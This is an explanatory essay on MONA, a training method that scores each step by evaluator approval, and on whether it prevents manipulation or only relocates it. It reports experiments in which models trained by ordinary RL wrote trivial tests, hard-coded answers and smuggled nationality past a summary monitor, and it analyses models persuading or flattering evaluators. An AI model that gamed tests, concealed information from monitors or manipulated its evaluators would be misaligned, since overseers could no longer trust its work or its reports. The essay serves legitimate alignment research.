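# Training AI on short-horizon approval: does it prevent manipulation or only relocate it?

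## Rewards, approval and the idea of training one step at a time

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its actions with a number called a reward, then adjusting the system so that the kinds of action that scored high become more likely. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that major model families made reinforcement learning a default part of training after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Much of that training rewards answers that a program can check. A lot of useful work can't be checked this way, and there the choice of what to score matters a great deal.

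Suppose a company trains an assistant that books travel. A user who has to give a talk in Lisbon asks it for a trip. The assistant writes down what she needs, searches, picks a flight, picks a hotel and sends her an itinerary. Each of these is a *step*: one unit of action, after which the assistant gets a score or some response from its environment, such as a page of search results. Whoever gives the scores is the *evaluator*, perhaps the user, perhaps a paid rater or another model. (AI papers usually say "overseer".)

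The evaluator can wait until the user is home and score what happened, such as whether she got to her talk, what the trip cost and how she rated it. This score is an *outcome reward*. Or the evaluator can score how good a proposed booking looks before anyone pays for it, which is *approval*. Approval can take later consequences into account, because the evaluator can see in advance that a flight landing forty minutes before the talk is a bad idea. But it is a forecast, and the score stays the same whatever happens afterwards.

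Ordinary reinforcement learning (ordinary RL) trains each action on the sum of its own reward and the rewards that come later, which is how a system learns to plan. For example, booking a refundable fare may earn the assistant slightly less reward on the day, but the total is still higher on average if conferences often move. Given enough trips, the assistant learns to book refundable fares without anyone explaining them.

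### Reward hacking, in one step and in several

The same sum can be high for plans that nobody wanted. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score through behaviour that the designer would reject if they understood it. Researchers have discussed it by name since at least 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues) listed it among five practical problems. It still occurs in recent work. In training runs described in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model's score from an automated evaluator kept rising, while its results on a separate test rose at first and then fell. The model had learned habits that earned high scores, such as asking several questions in one reply.

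*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), the Google DeepMind paper at the centre of this subject, divides reward hacking by the number of steps it takes. In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action scores well. For example, the travel assistant describes a hotel next to a building site as "in a fast-changing quarter", and the evaluator approves. In *multi-step reward hacking*, the undesired strategy runs over several steps, and at least two of them are each necessary, but not sufficient alone, for the high total reward.

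An invented example shows how the longer kind arises. Suppose the evaluator first scores the assistant's list of what the user needs, and later scores the booking against that list. A thorough list (arrive the evening before, no overnight layover, a hotel within walking distance) scores 0.8, but it is hard to satisfy, so the booking scores 0.5. A thin list that includes only arrival before the talk scores 0.6, because the evaluator finds it a bit sparse, but almost any flight satisfies it, so the booking scores 1.0. The totals are 1.3 for the thorough list and 1.6 for the thin one. Ordinary RL therefore pushes the assistant towards thin lists, even though the evaluator preferred the thorough one when scoring the lists themselves. If the list-writing step is trained only on its own score, the assistant is pushed towards the thorough list, which scores 0.8 against 0.6. One of the MONA experiments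 has the same structure, with software tests in place of the list.

Long tasks worry safety researchers partly because an early action can spoil the evaluation of a later one, as the thin list shows. Another reason is that long plans can go beyond what the evaluator understands. David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, said in episode 43 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025) that a system has a larger attack surface over ten steps than in one, with far more ways to trick an evaluator. It can also drift, through moves that each look only slightly odd, into situations so unfamiliar that the evaluator trusts the numerical score over their own understanding. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. The reward in Go is simply winning, so a baffling move that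 scores well is good. When the reward is imperfect, the evaluator cannot reliably tell whether a baffling plan that scores well is a discovery or a hack.

Most of this is argument, with less measurement to support it. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that exploitation may grow on longer tasks, through a sequence of intermediate actions instead of a single shortcut, but leaves the question to future work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* included training runs on whole conversations as well as single replies, with every reply in a conversation sharing the credit for the conversation's score. Reward hacking also appeared in the whole-conversation runs, partly through the same tricks. So training over a longer horizon does not by itself guarantee cleverer hacks, at least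 at the scale of a simulated conversation.

### Where the idea came from

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents, which would choose, at each moment, the action that a particular person would rate highest after considering it at length. A goal-directed travel assistant looks for whatever leads to a five-star review, while an approval-directed one looks for the booking that the user would call the best after a few hours of thought. Christiano expected this design's mistakes to be fairly gentle, because a careless evaluator would get a careless assistant rather than a hostile one. Much of the dispute is about whether that holds once the assistant gets good at winning approval.

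The terms "process" and "outcome" spread with *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 post by Ought, the organisation then building the AI research assistant Elicit. Ought gave two reasons for building systems from steps that people can understand and supervising those steps directly. First, tasks such as decades-long forecasts or policy advice provide hardly any outcomes to train on. Second, where outcome measures do exist, a capable enough system will eventually game them if corrupting the measure is easier than doing the work. In one of Ought's examples, developers could train an adviser on business decisions using the returns its decisions produced, or they could train it to imitate actions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand, with AI tools to help the supervisor check.

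Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, listed "process-based" systems among the limited kinds of AI that a cautious company might build, meaning systems that earn rewards for plans people approve of and rarely or never for results. He listed "myopic" systems, which do not plan many steps ahead, as a separate item. In the fuller version that he explained to Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AI safety, the two had merged. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, admits that it took a 7,000-word comment thread to understand it, and then sets it out as a procedure:

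- The AI thinks about what to do next while it has no access to the outside world.
- It proposes a step, such as sending a certain email.
- On a small fraction of occasions, people freeze everything and judge how reasonable the proposal looks, before anyone carries it out.
- That judgement trains only what the AI did since its previous proposal.

In Byrnes's reading, Ought's version depends on keeping the opaque part of the computation small, while Karnofsky's does not. Karnofsky's version lets the AI brainstorm for five hours in a way that nobody can follow, as long as no training signal ever passes back through a stretch in which the AI acted on the world and the consequences played out. Byrnes concedes that this procedure trains the AI to make its proposals look better than they are, and he expects its explanations to gradually turn into manipulation of the people who audit it. He accepts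 Karnofsky's reply that this is a much smaller danger than an AI that learns to seize power, but he doubts that a system trained this way could do much useful work.

The MONA paper appeared in January 2025 and turned the idea into a defined method with experiments. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the two halves of the name refer to different horizons. The *reward horizon* is how far into the future an action's effects can count towards its score. It can be long in MONA, because the evaluator judges whether an action will prove useful later. The *optimisation horizon* is the number of steps whose scores are used to train an action, and in MONA it is normally one, the action's own step. Any foresight that training rewards therefore has to come from the evaluator. The travel assistant would still learn to buy refundable fares if the evaluator understood why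 they were useful.

### Scoring each step is not enough

"Process supervision" is also the name of a separate line of work on mathematics, in which people or models mark each line of a solution. The older method checks only the final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on grade-school word problems. Models trained on final answers alone got 23.5% of the answers wrong, close to the 22.3% for models trained to imitate worked solutions. But when the answer was right, the reasoning still contained a mistake 19.8% of the time for models trained on final answers, compared with 11.4% for those trained on worked solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used marks on individual steps to train a scoring model, which picked the best of 500 attempted solutions more reliably than scoring models trained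 on final answers.

Even when every step is scored, training can still reward a step for what follows it. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a scoring model rates each reasoning step, and the training procedure credits every token (a word or piece of a word) with the sum of the scores for its own step and all later steps. Training therefore reinforces an opening line for the high scores it sets up later. Under the same procedure, the travel assistant's thin list again gets more credit, 1.6 to 1.3, even though the evaluator scored both steps. This is Farquhar and colleagues' main objection to process supervision as a safety measure. They argue that if later rewards still reinforce earlier steps, the system learns both to follow a process that looks good and to collect a high total by any undetected means.

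Uesato and colleagues also ran a different version of step-scored training in mathematics, which treats each step as its own episode. The model writes 96 candidates for the next step, the highest-scoring one is kept, and the model later learns to imitate the solutions built this way. Later scores don't affect the credit an earlier step receives. The annotators whose marks lie behind the scores did look ahead, counting a step as a major mistake if it put the correct solution out of reach. This method is very close to MONA. The same paper also contains the safety argument, with an example that fits the travel assistant. An assistant trained on a user's total satisfaction could score higher by nudging her tastes towards whatever is easiest to supply. Training on her judgement of each action might not stop such nudges, but it would not reward them for their later effects.

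Outcomes can also enter through the score. Human marks are expensive, so researchers often generate them automatically, for instance by having a model finish a solution many times from a given line and counting how often it reaches the right answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review of these methods, points out that such labels still depend on the final answer. This does little harm when the final answer is checked against a key that can't be persuaded. For the travel assistant, however, it would mean scoring each list by how well the later bookings compared with it, which would reward the thin list again. MONA therefore rules out approval based on the observed consequences of the action.

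Good results on math word problems are weak evidence about assistants that deal with people, because mathematics is a favorable test case. Uesato and colleagues warn that a wrong step in a calculation seldom helps anyone reach the right answer, whereas manipulating a user may well raise the satisfaction she reports.

### The doubt, and the question

Firms offer a comparison, because boards, investors and superiors have long judged managers at short intervals and on partial information. Managers respond by improving the appearance of what their evaluators will see, and in surveys executives admit to giving up long-term value to meet a short-term target. Frequent judgement evidently does not stop *manipulation*, which here means raising an evaluator's score by changing what the evaluator sees or believes, without improving what is being judged. The comparison may make MONA look worse than it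 is. A manager cares about her career and next year's bonus, so her *goal horizon*, how far ahead she herself cares about results, stays long however short the reporting period is. Training one step at a time gives a model no reason to acquire a long horizon, though it does not guarantee that the model lacks one. Even a short horizon would not prevent all manipulation, since a manager who cares only about her next evaluation still has a reason to flatter the evaluator.

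There is a general reason to suspect that training on short-horizon approval only relocates manipulation rather than preventing it, so that it reappears by another route once training has closed the first. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, observes that each component added to a reward gives the system one more thing to exploit, and approval is such a component. Farquhar and colleagues partly expect this, since they aim to replace multi-step reward hacking with the single-step kind, which they think is easier to catch.

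If the developers of the travel assistant switched from ordinary RL to one-step approval, the thin lists would disappear whether the method prevents manipulation or only relocates it. If it prevents manipulation, the trips would also get better by some measure that the assistant cannot influence, such as what users tell an independent surveyor a month later. If it relocates manipulation, the hotel descriptions would become warmer, the reasons for each booking would become more persuasive, and approval would rise, but the trips would be no better than before. An evaluator who looked only at the approval scores could not tell which had happened.

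## What one-step approval training removes and what it leaves

MONA shortens only the optimisation horizon. The reward horizon stays long, and developers cannot directly set the goal horizon, because it is a property of whichever model results from training.

### Three horizons and four cases

People who complain about short-termism in firms rarely distinguish these horizons, but comparing managers with models without doing so leads to mistakes. A manager is not trained by an algorithm, so the nearest equivalent of her optimisation horizon is the series of future evaluations she considers when she acts.

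| Case | Reward horizon | Optimisation horizon | Goal horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager with a quarterly bonus | One quarter | Every later bonus she expects to collect | Her career, or longer |
| Manager paid in shares | Years, through investors' forecasts | Until she sells | Her career, or longer |
| Ordinary RL | Often just the present step | All remaining steps of the task | Not set directly, but training favours planning to the end of the task |
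| MONA | As far as the evaluator can foresee | One step | Not set directly, and training gives no reason for a long one |

The quarterly bonus is nearly the opposite of MONA, because it measures three months of results while the manager who earns it plans around many later bonuses. The share price is a better match because it reflects a forecast. Investors pay today for profits they expect in several years, much as a MONA evaluator approves today of a booking that should work out next month. But the manager will probably still own shares next year, so she also gains from anything she does now that makes next year's investors easier to impress. MONA doesn't reward a model for making a later evaluator easier to impress, though it still rewards the model for impressing the current one.

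The order of events also differs. A pay scheme acts on somebody who already plans ahead, whereas a model's planning comes at least partly from its training. (Models may acquire long-range goals in other ways, which is a separate question.)

### What each method maximises

Write r(t) for the score that reflects what step t achieves straight away, and T for the last step of the task. Ordinary RL searches for a way of acting that makes the following sum as large as possible on average, starting from any step t:

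r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t)·r(T)

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later scores count for less. At γ = 0.9, a score ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value. At γ = 0, only r(t) counts, and the training is completely short-sighted, or myopic.

Myopia alone would make a poor travel assistant. Suppose a refundable fare scores 0.6 on the day and a cheaper non-refundable one scores 0.7. Training on r(t) alone favours the cheap fare, however often conferences move. MONA therefore adds a second term, A(t), which is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. It maximises

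r(t) + A(t)

If the evaluator adds 0.2 to the refundable fare because talks often move, that fare scores 0.8 and the alternative scores 0.7. The evaluator need not report the two parts of the score separately. In two of their three experiments, Farquhar and colleagues used a single score for each step and treated it as covering both parts. They also gave ordinary RL the same scores, so the methods differed only in whether later scores counted.

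Good approval can make up for the later rewards that one-step training leaves out. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval score A(t) equals the total reward the best possible policy would collect after the action, MONA finds a policy (a rule that gives an action for every situation) that is also optimal under ordinary RL. This is reassuring about capability but much less so about safety. If the rewards are flawed, the policy that collects the most reward may be a reward hack, and approval that perfectly forecast that reward would teach the model the hack one step at a time. Filan made the same point in his interview with Lindner, noting that approval of this kind turns the method back into ordinary RL. MONA's protection therefore comes from the difference between what the evaluator would endorse and what the flawed rewards would reinforce. An evaluator who accurately forecast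 future rewards without considering how the model would obtain them would remove that protection.

Between the two methods lies a version with an adjustable window of M steps. It adds up the immediate scores inside the window and finishes with one approval score for the position reached at the end:

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + … + γ^M·r(t+M) + A(t+M+1)

When M is zero, this formula still places the approval one step later than MONA's own objective does, which looks like a quirk of notation. A larger M lets the model learn more from experience and rely less on the evaluator's foresight. The window gives nearby scores a lot of weight and excludes all scores beyond it, whereas a discount factor gradually reduces the weight of later scores.

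When the window covers more than one step, scores outside it can still influence a step indirectly. Suppose the window covers the present step and the next one. Training then credits the list-writing step with the score of the flight search that follows. But training also shapes how the assistant searches, and it credits the search with the score of the booking that comes next. The booking score can therefore affect the list, although it lies outside the list's window. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this coupling and call its effects hard to predict, though likely to be milder than those of optimising the later score directly. This indirect influence does not arise when the window is a single step.

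It also matters how the objective counts approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) sums approval over h steps, whereas the original takes it once, at the end of the window. This makes little difference when h = 1, but when h = 4 an action earns credit for approval that arrives up to three steps later, so the model can again gain from influencing the evaluator in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues think that, as a rough rule of thumb, increasing M trades safety for performance. They also give a counterexample, which Lindner described to Filan with illustrative numbers. An agent chooses between two paths. The upper path gives rewards of +1, then −10, then +100, and the lower path gives −1, then +10, then −100. An agent trained on one step takes the upper path, because +1 beats −1. An agent trained on two steps compares −9 with +9 and takes the lower path. An agent trained on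 all three compares +91 with −91 and takes the upper path, so in this case training on two steps gives a worse long-run result than training on one.

One-step training can also reinforce the opening move of a long reward hack if that move scores well for unrelated reasons. Farquhar and colleagues therefore do not claim to have proved that MONA rules out multi-step hacks. They argue that stumbling on a hack is much less dangerous than searching for one, because few long plans both look good and turn out badly by chance. Lindner said the team had looked for assumptions that would support a stronger theorem and found none they were happy with.

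### The incentive theorem

They do prove a narrower result about incentives. It relies on a definition from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which analyses AI systems with causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, and special marks identify the system's decision and the quantities its objective counts. One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and through their effect on the user's opinions.

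A recommender system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a user's opinions if changing them is a means to more clicks. The test is whether, under every optimal policy, the expected number of clicks would change if the user's opinions were those that a different choice of posts would have produced and everything else stayed fixed. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to something the objective counts. Their remedy for the recommender is to reward the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original tastes. Posts can still change her opinions, but the changed opinions no longer affect the reward. Farquhar and colleagues regard this design as a special case of MONA in which approval is the only reward.

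Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper applies the arrow rule to step-by-step training. Under ordinary RL, an action affects the present state, which affects each later state in turn. Each state affects its own score, and the objective counts every score, so the agent has a control incentive on the present state, all later states and all their scores. Under MONA, actions affect states in the same way, but the objective for the present action counts only the present reward, r(t), and the present approval, A(t). Chains of arrows lead to these two scores through the present state but not through anything later. The agent therefore has an incentive to control its present state, reward and approval, but not later states or scores.

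So training rewards the travel assistant for making a list that scores well, but not for making one that is easy to satisfy later.

The theorem rules out an incentive when the diagram has no chain of arrows, whatever the numbers are, but a chain shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, since it cannot compare the strength of different incentives. Their definition of an incentive also ignores side effects, so an assistant with no incentive to affect next month's evaluations may still affect them. It may even continue reward hacks that training does not encourage, if it learned the inclination elsewhere.

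The result also depends on MONA's rule against basing approval on observed consequences. Without this rule, an arrow would run from a later state to A(t), and the agent would again have an incentive to control that state.

A MONA agent still has an incentive to control approval, and this is the part of the theorem that matters most for manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge it, giving the example of an agent that makes a human rater believe an action will turn out well. No redesign of the diagram could remove this incentive without breaking the method, because the same incentive makes the training useful. The assistant can raise A(t) by choosing a better flight or by describing a bad flight more attractively. Both affect approval through the same arrow in the diagram, so only the evaluator's judgement can distinguish them.

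### A constructed example with two steps

The numbers in this example are invented, but the setup follows the coding task in the MONA paper, in which a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Suppose the evaluator gives thorough tests 0.8 and trivial tests, which almost any program would pass, 0.7. The code's score is the share of tests it passes, which is 0.6 for thorough tests and 1.0 for trivial ones.

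| First step | Score for tests | Score for code | What ordinary RL counts | What MONA counts for the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Trivial tests | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Trivial tests with a persuasive note | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

As with the thin travel list, the first two rows show ordinary RL picking the trivial tests, by 1.7 to 1.4, and MONA picking the thorough ones, by 0.8 to 0.7. Trivial tests earn an extra 0.4 in the second step, so under ordinary RL the evaluator would have to prefer thorough tests by more than 0.4 to prevent the hack. Under MONA any preference for thorough tests is enough, so the evaluator does not have to understand the hack. A vague feeling that the trivial tests are not quite thorough enough is sufficient, and an evaluator may well have that feeling without being able to explain it.

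Now suppose the model attaches a note to the trivial tests, saying that short test suites are easier to maintain and catch most errors in practice, and the evaluator finds this persuasive and adds 0.2. The trivial tests then score 0.9, and MONA picks them too. The resulting program is as bad as the one from ordinary RL, and the code still scores 1.0, even though MONA gave the tests no credit for that later score. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, this is now a single-step hack rather than a multi-step one, because MONA picks the trivial tests for their own score.

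In this example, the reversal happens only if persuasion raises the score of the trivial tests by at least 0.1 more than it raises the score of the thorough ones. If the model could write an equally effective note for the thorough tests, they would score 1.0 and MONA would still choose them. Persuasion could help either option more. Thorough tests give the model more evidence to cite in an honest note, but the evaluator has more doubts about trivial tests, so a note has more doubts to remove. A ceiling on scores also helps the trivial tests. If no score can exceed 1.0 and each note is worth 0.3, both sets of tests score 1.0 and the evaluator's preference disappears.

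In a tie, one-step training pushes in neither direction, so the model keeps its earlier tendency or drifts. Ordinary RL still pushes hard toward the trivial tests, because they bring the extra 0.4 later. MONA is therefore better here, but its good result depends on the model's starting habits rather than on the evaluator.

Filan asked Lindner why MONA would avoid trivial tests if the evaluator marked only for correctness, since trivial tests are correct and the shortest to write. Lindner answered that a model would probably not start out writing trivial tests and that nothing in one-step training would push it towards them, but he conceded that a reward for simplicity could change this. He also thought that the automated evaluator in the experiment had in practice slightly favoured more comprehensive tests, although it was instructed to mark correctness. The team did not run a version that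 rewarded correctness alone. Lindner considers the slightly biased evaluator more realistic, since a person would also find it odd to see the same weak test every time. That is plausible for tests, but less clear for work where the weak version does not look odd.

### How much persuasion pays

So far the model has chosen between two options, one of them persuasive. In most tasks persuasion comes in degrees, and its effects may last beyond the step in which the model uses it. The optimisation horizon then affects how much persuasion the training encourages.

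Some kinds of influence lower a system's score at first and raise it later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy post −100, but it changes him, and he rates each later one +100. Over three or more steps the total is positive, so a system trained on the sum of Bob's ratings will convert him. Training on one step at a time would count only the −100, so the system would leave him alone. If Bob already believes in conspiracies, however, the next post earns +100 immediately, and one-step training rewards it too.

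Other influence raises scores both now and later, as when flattery puts an evaluator in a good mood that lasts. A second constructed example shows how training affects this kind of influence. Suppose a model can put an amount m of effort into persuasion. This raises its present score by m but carries a penalty of c·m²/2. The penalty might be space in the reply, attention taken from the real work, or the risk that the evaluator notices and marks the model down. Because m is squared, each extra bit of persuasion adds a larger penalty than the last. A share d of the gain persists from each step to the next, so the same persuasion adds d·m to the next score, d²·m to the one after, and so on.

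Under one-step training the model gains m − c·m²/2. One more unit of persuasion brings in 1 and costs c·m, so the best amount is where these are equal:

m = 1/c

Under ordinary RL with H steps to go and no discounting, each unit brings in 1 now, d in the next step, d² in the one after, and so on up to d^(H−1). The best amount is

m = (1 + d + d² + … + d^(H−1))/c

With d = 0.9 and H = 10, the sum in brackets is about 6.5, so ordinary RL encourages about 6.5 times as much persuasion as one-step training in the first of the ten steps. The ratio falls as the task goes on, because fewer steps remain for the persuasion to affect, and in the last step the two methods encourage the same amount. Over all ten steps, ordinary RL encourages about 4.1 times as much.

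One-step training reduces this manipulation but doesn't eliminate it, and the size of the reduction depends on d. If the evaluator forgets each flattering remark immediately (d = 0), the horizon makes no difference. If half the effect persists from one step to the next (d = 0.5), the ratio for the first step is about 2, and if all of it persists (d = 1), the ratio is 10. One-step training therefore helps most when an evaluator deals with the same system repeatedly and carries impressions from one step to the next, and it doesn't reduce persuasion that works once and fades.

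Persuasion still has lasting effects on the evaluator when training stops counting them. A one-step model that uses 1/c of persuasion at every step makes the evaluator more favourable each time. By the tenth step its score is about 6.5/c too high, and only 1/c of that comes from persuasion at that step. Under ordinary RL the score would be about 23.5/c too high. This is a large improvement, but over a long series of steps a model can still badly mislead an evaluator without ever having had a reason to plan for it.

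The cost of persuasion, c, appears in both formulas and cancels out of their ratio. If better checking doubled c, both training methods would encourage half as much persuasion. The effects of better checking and one-step training therefore multiply, and neither measure substitutes for the other. If c is close to zero, 1/c is large, and a model trained one step at a time will still use a lot of persuasion.

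The example assumes that persuasion raises the model's later scores, but it could also lower them. Suppose a pushy recommendation raises the present score by m, but annoys the user enough to lower each of the next nine scores by a tenth of m. The total gain over ten steps is then only 0.1·m. Ordinary RL would settle on m = 0.1/c, while one-step training would still settle on m = 1/c, ten times as much. The long horizon restrains manipulation here because training counts the later loss of trust, and MONA removes that restraint. The evaluator can restore it by foreseeing the annoyance and lowering A(t), but only by recognising the pushiness while it is working. Carroll and colleagues note more generally that long enough horizons will, under weak conditions, always create incentives to influence people, while shorter ones can create different incentives to do so. They call the optimisation horizon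 a useful but imperfect lever.

### Long-run pressure from outside the objective

All of this assumes that only the one-step objective shapes the model. In practice, developers also tune settings, compare versions and discard the ones they like less. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how such procedures affect learners that are supposed to be myopic.

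In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 in the present round and raises it by 1 in the next. An agent trained only on its present reward should therefore always defect, and the plain one-step learners almost always did. The experimenters then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and at intervals replaces the weakest fifth with copies of learners from the strongest fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. The training objective still covered only one step, but the copying favored learners that happened to cooperate, because their earlier moves had raised their current rewards.

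A leak also appeared without any outer procedure in Q-learning, a common method in which the learner keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. An agent set to count only the present reward still kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its last action, so it mostly cooperated in rounds that followed cooperation, when rewards were higher regardless of its present action. It wrongly credited those higher rewards to the present action.

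In this test, cooperation with one's future self stands for any investment in later reward, such as a thin list of travel requirements. If the developers trained twenty travel assistants on one-step approval and each month kept the few with the best user reviews, they would be selecting for whatever produces good reviews, including thin lists, even if they kept outcomes out of the approval scores.

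As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that one learner's investments benefit another. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation nearly to the level of the plain learners in most settings, although cooperation still reached 20% with small populations and very frequent replacement. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training also made users' interests shift faster and further. These systems were tiny, and the agent in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number, so the results show that such leaks exist but give little idea of their size in a language model. They suggest that developers who want to keep the benefit of one-step training should avoid choosing between trained versions based on long-run results that the models can influence.

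## What the experiments on MONA found

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small environments, built so that a multi-step reward hack would increase the agent's reward. In two of them, a language model writes something and then must act on it. In the third, a much simpler agent pushes boxes around a grid, which allows for longer plans.

In the main experiments, the same behaviour got the same score under ordinary RL and MONA. The methods differed only in whether later scores also trained earlier steps. For MONA, the researchers let the model finish an episode, split the record into one-step episodes and ran the usual training update on each. If ordinary RL learns a hack and MONA doesn't, a better-informed evaluator can't be the reason, because the scoring was the same.

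### Writing tests, then code

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, receives a programming exercise in plain English, such as working out whether a triangle has two equal sides. It writes ten tests, each with an input and the output a correct program should return, and then writes the program.

The evaluator for the first step is a copy of the same model that training does not change. It gives each test 1 point if the input is valid and the expected output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds and 0 if neither, then averages over the tests. The program's score is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus a penalty for length. The instructions don't tell the evaluator to check whether the tests cover the difficult cases, so ten correct tests that almost any program would pass can get full marks.

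The team measured the programs' quality with separate, better tests that were not used in training. Over ten training runs per method, each with a different random seed, ordinary RL reached a higher training score than MONA but wrote worse programs. Telling prevention from relocation requires an outside measure like these tests, which the model could not influence, and on them MONA's improvement was real.

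The transcripts show how the hack developed. After 300 to 400 training updates, both models were writing reasonable code, but their tests had begun to differ. For an exercise on capitalising the first and last letter of every word, the ordinary RL model tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences and single letters. By about 500 updates, the ordinary RL model answered a sorting exercise with a program that returned its input unchanged, and wrote the same test ten times using a list that was already in order. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. The ordinary RL model later moved on to programs that return a fixed value whatever the input. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that both models had tried multi-step hacks during training, but only ordinary RL reinforced them.

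The weights strongly favored the hack under ordinary RL. The team gave the tests' score a tenth of the weight of the program's score, so the difference between perfect and worthless tests counted for about as much as passing one extra test out of ten. An evaluator who disliked trivial tests would have had almost no influence on the total. Under MONA, the weight doesn't affect which tests score best, because the first step's reward doesn't include the second's. The experiment doesn't show how much raising the weight would have helped under ordinary RL, but it probably wouldn't have helped a lot, since the instructions gave the evaluator little reason to prefer thorough tests.

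### What the evaluator preferred

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan questioned how much credit MONA deserved for the thorough tests, since Lindner attributed them mainly to the evaluator's slight, unstated preference for fuller ones. If Lindner is right, the good result depended on a preference that nobody had designed or measured.

Lindner replied that both methods used the same evaluator, with the same preferences, and only ordinary RL led to hacking. This is a good answer about what caused the hacking, but it doesn't explain the thorough tests. Filan worried that if people rewarded the preparation for a hack as highly as ordinary work, the outcome would depend heavily on what a model happened to try first.

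Lindner doubted that such ties would be common, because the first step of a hack tends to look odd for the task, and even an unreliable evaluator should rate it slightly lower on average.

Strict marking for correctness might even favour trivial tests, because ambitious tests are easier to get wrong. In the capitalisation exercise, the MONA model made a mistake in a test that used a five-word sentence. A model that tested only single words would have had fewer chances to lose points. However, the evaluator's instructions do allow some judgement beyond correctness. They explain how to mark each test, but they also describe the final score as a measure of the set's overall quality and effectiveness, and a language model may well have responded to that description.

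The dataset includes a solution to every exercise, so a fairly inexpensive follow-up experiment could use a program to check each test against the solution and award points for correctness alone. If MONA still produced thorough tests, the model's starting habits would be enough to explain them. If the tests became trivial, the evaluator's taste must have been responsible for the original result. The existing experiment supports a narrower claim, that even an evaluator's slight preference for good work can influence what the model learns under one-step training.

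Filan also asked about the second step, where a program can score full marks by listing the expected answer to each test in a long chain of if-statements. This hack needs no preparation, so MONA doesn't protect against it. Lindner said that it sometimes appeared, more often under ordinary RL than under MONA, and that the length penalty was there to limit it. The penalty subtracted 0.002 points per character, or between 0.2 and 1.0 for a typical program, so it could cancel everything a program earned by passing tests. It also made the multi-step hack more rewarding, because trivial tests allow shorter programs. The difference between the two methods is therefore partly due to a penalty meant for a different hack, which the designers had been able to see.

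### Loan decisions without nationality

In the second environment, the evaluator has to enforce a rule that a model can break subtly. The same Gemini model reads invented loan applications that state the applicant's nationality, income, expenses and a few other facts. It summarizes each application, then accepts or rejects it after seeing only the summary. It is supposed to ignore nationality. A frozen copy of the model reads the summary and deducts up to 1 point for references to nationality, including indirect ones. The decision earns +1 if it matches the recorded answer and −1 if it doesn't.

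Farquhar and colleagues set the recorded answers so that breaking the rule would raise the score. The recorded answer is "accept" for every Welsh applicant and "reject" for every English one, so nationality always predicts it, while comparing income with expenses predicts it 70% of the time. The best average score without using nationality is therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Over five runs per method, MONA scored roughly 0.4 and ordinary RL scored much higher. The evaluator deducted almost nothing from either method, so the ordinary RL model must have passed the information through the summary in a form the evaluator missed. As a check, the team swapped only the nationality in each application and kept the recorded answer the same. The ordinary RL model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score hardly changed.

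To check whether this was a multi-step hack, the team gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model and had it make the decisions. Early in ordinary RL, the untrained copy did nearly as well as the trained model, so the hack needed little coordination between the two steps. Later the gap widened, which suggests that the trained model's two steps had adapted to each other.

A sign error makes the loan result harder to interpret. In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the deduction, so the model earned points for mentioning nationality. Ordinary RL still produced much the same behaviour, with the model leaving nationality out of its summaries while using it in its decisions. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. If so, the evaluator's score had little effect on the summaries, and the experiment mostly tests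 the short optimisation horizon and provides hardly any evidence about approval.

Lindner told Filan why the result might weaken with stronger training. MONA trains the decision step on its own score, so that step can score higher by using any trace of nationality that a summary happens to contain. He guessed that the model hadn't learned to do this because the training was too weak or the model wasn't good enough at finding the traces. He also thought that a single fact with only two possible values, such as nationality here, could end up in a summary by accident much more easily than complicated information could.

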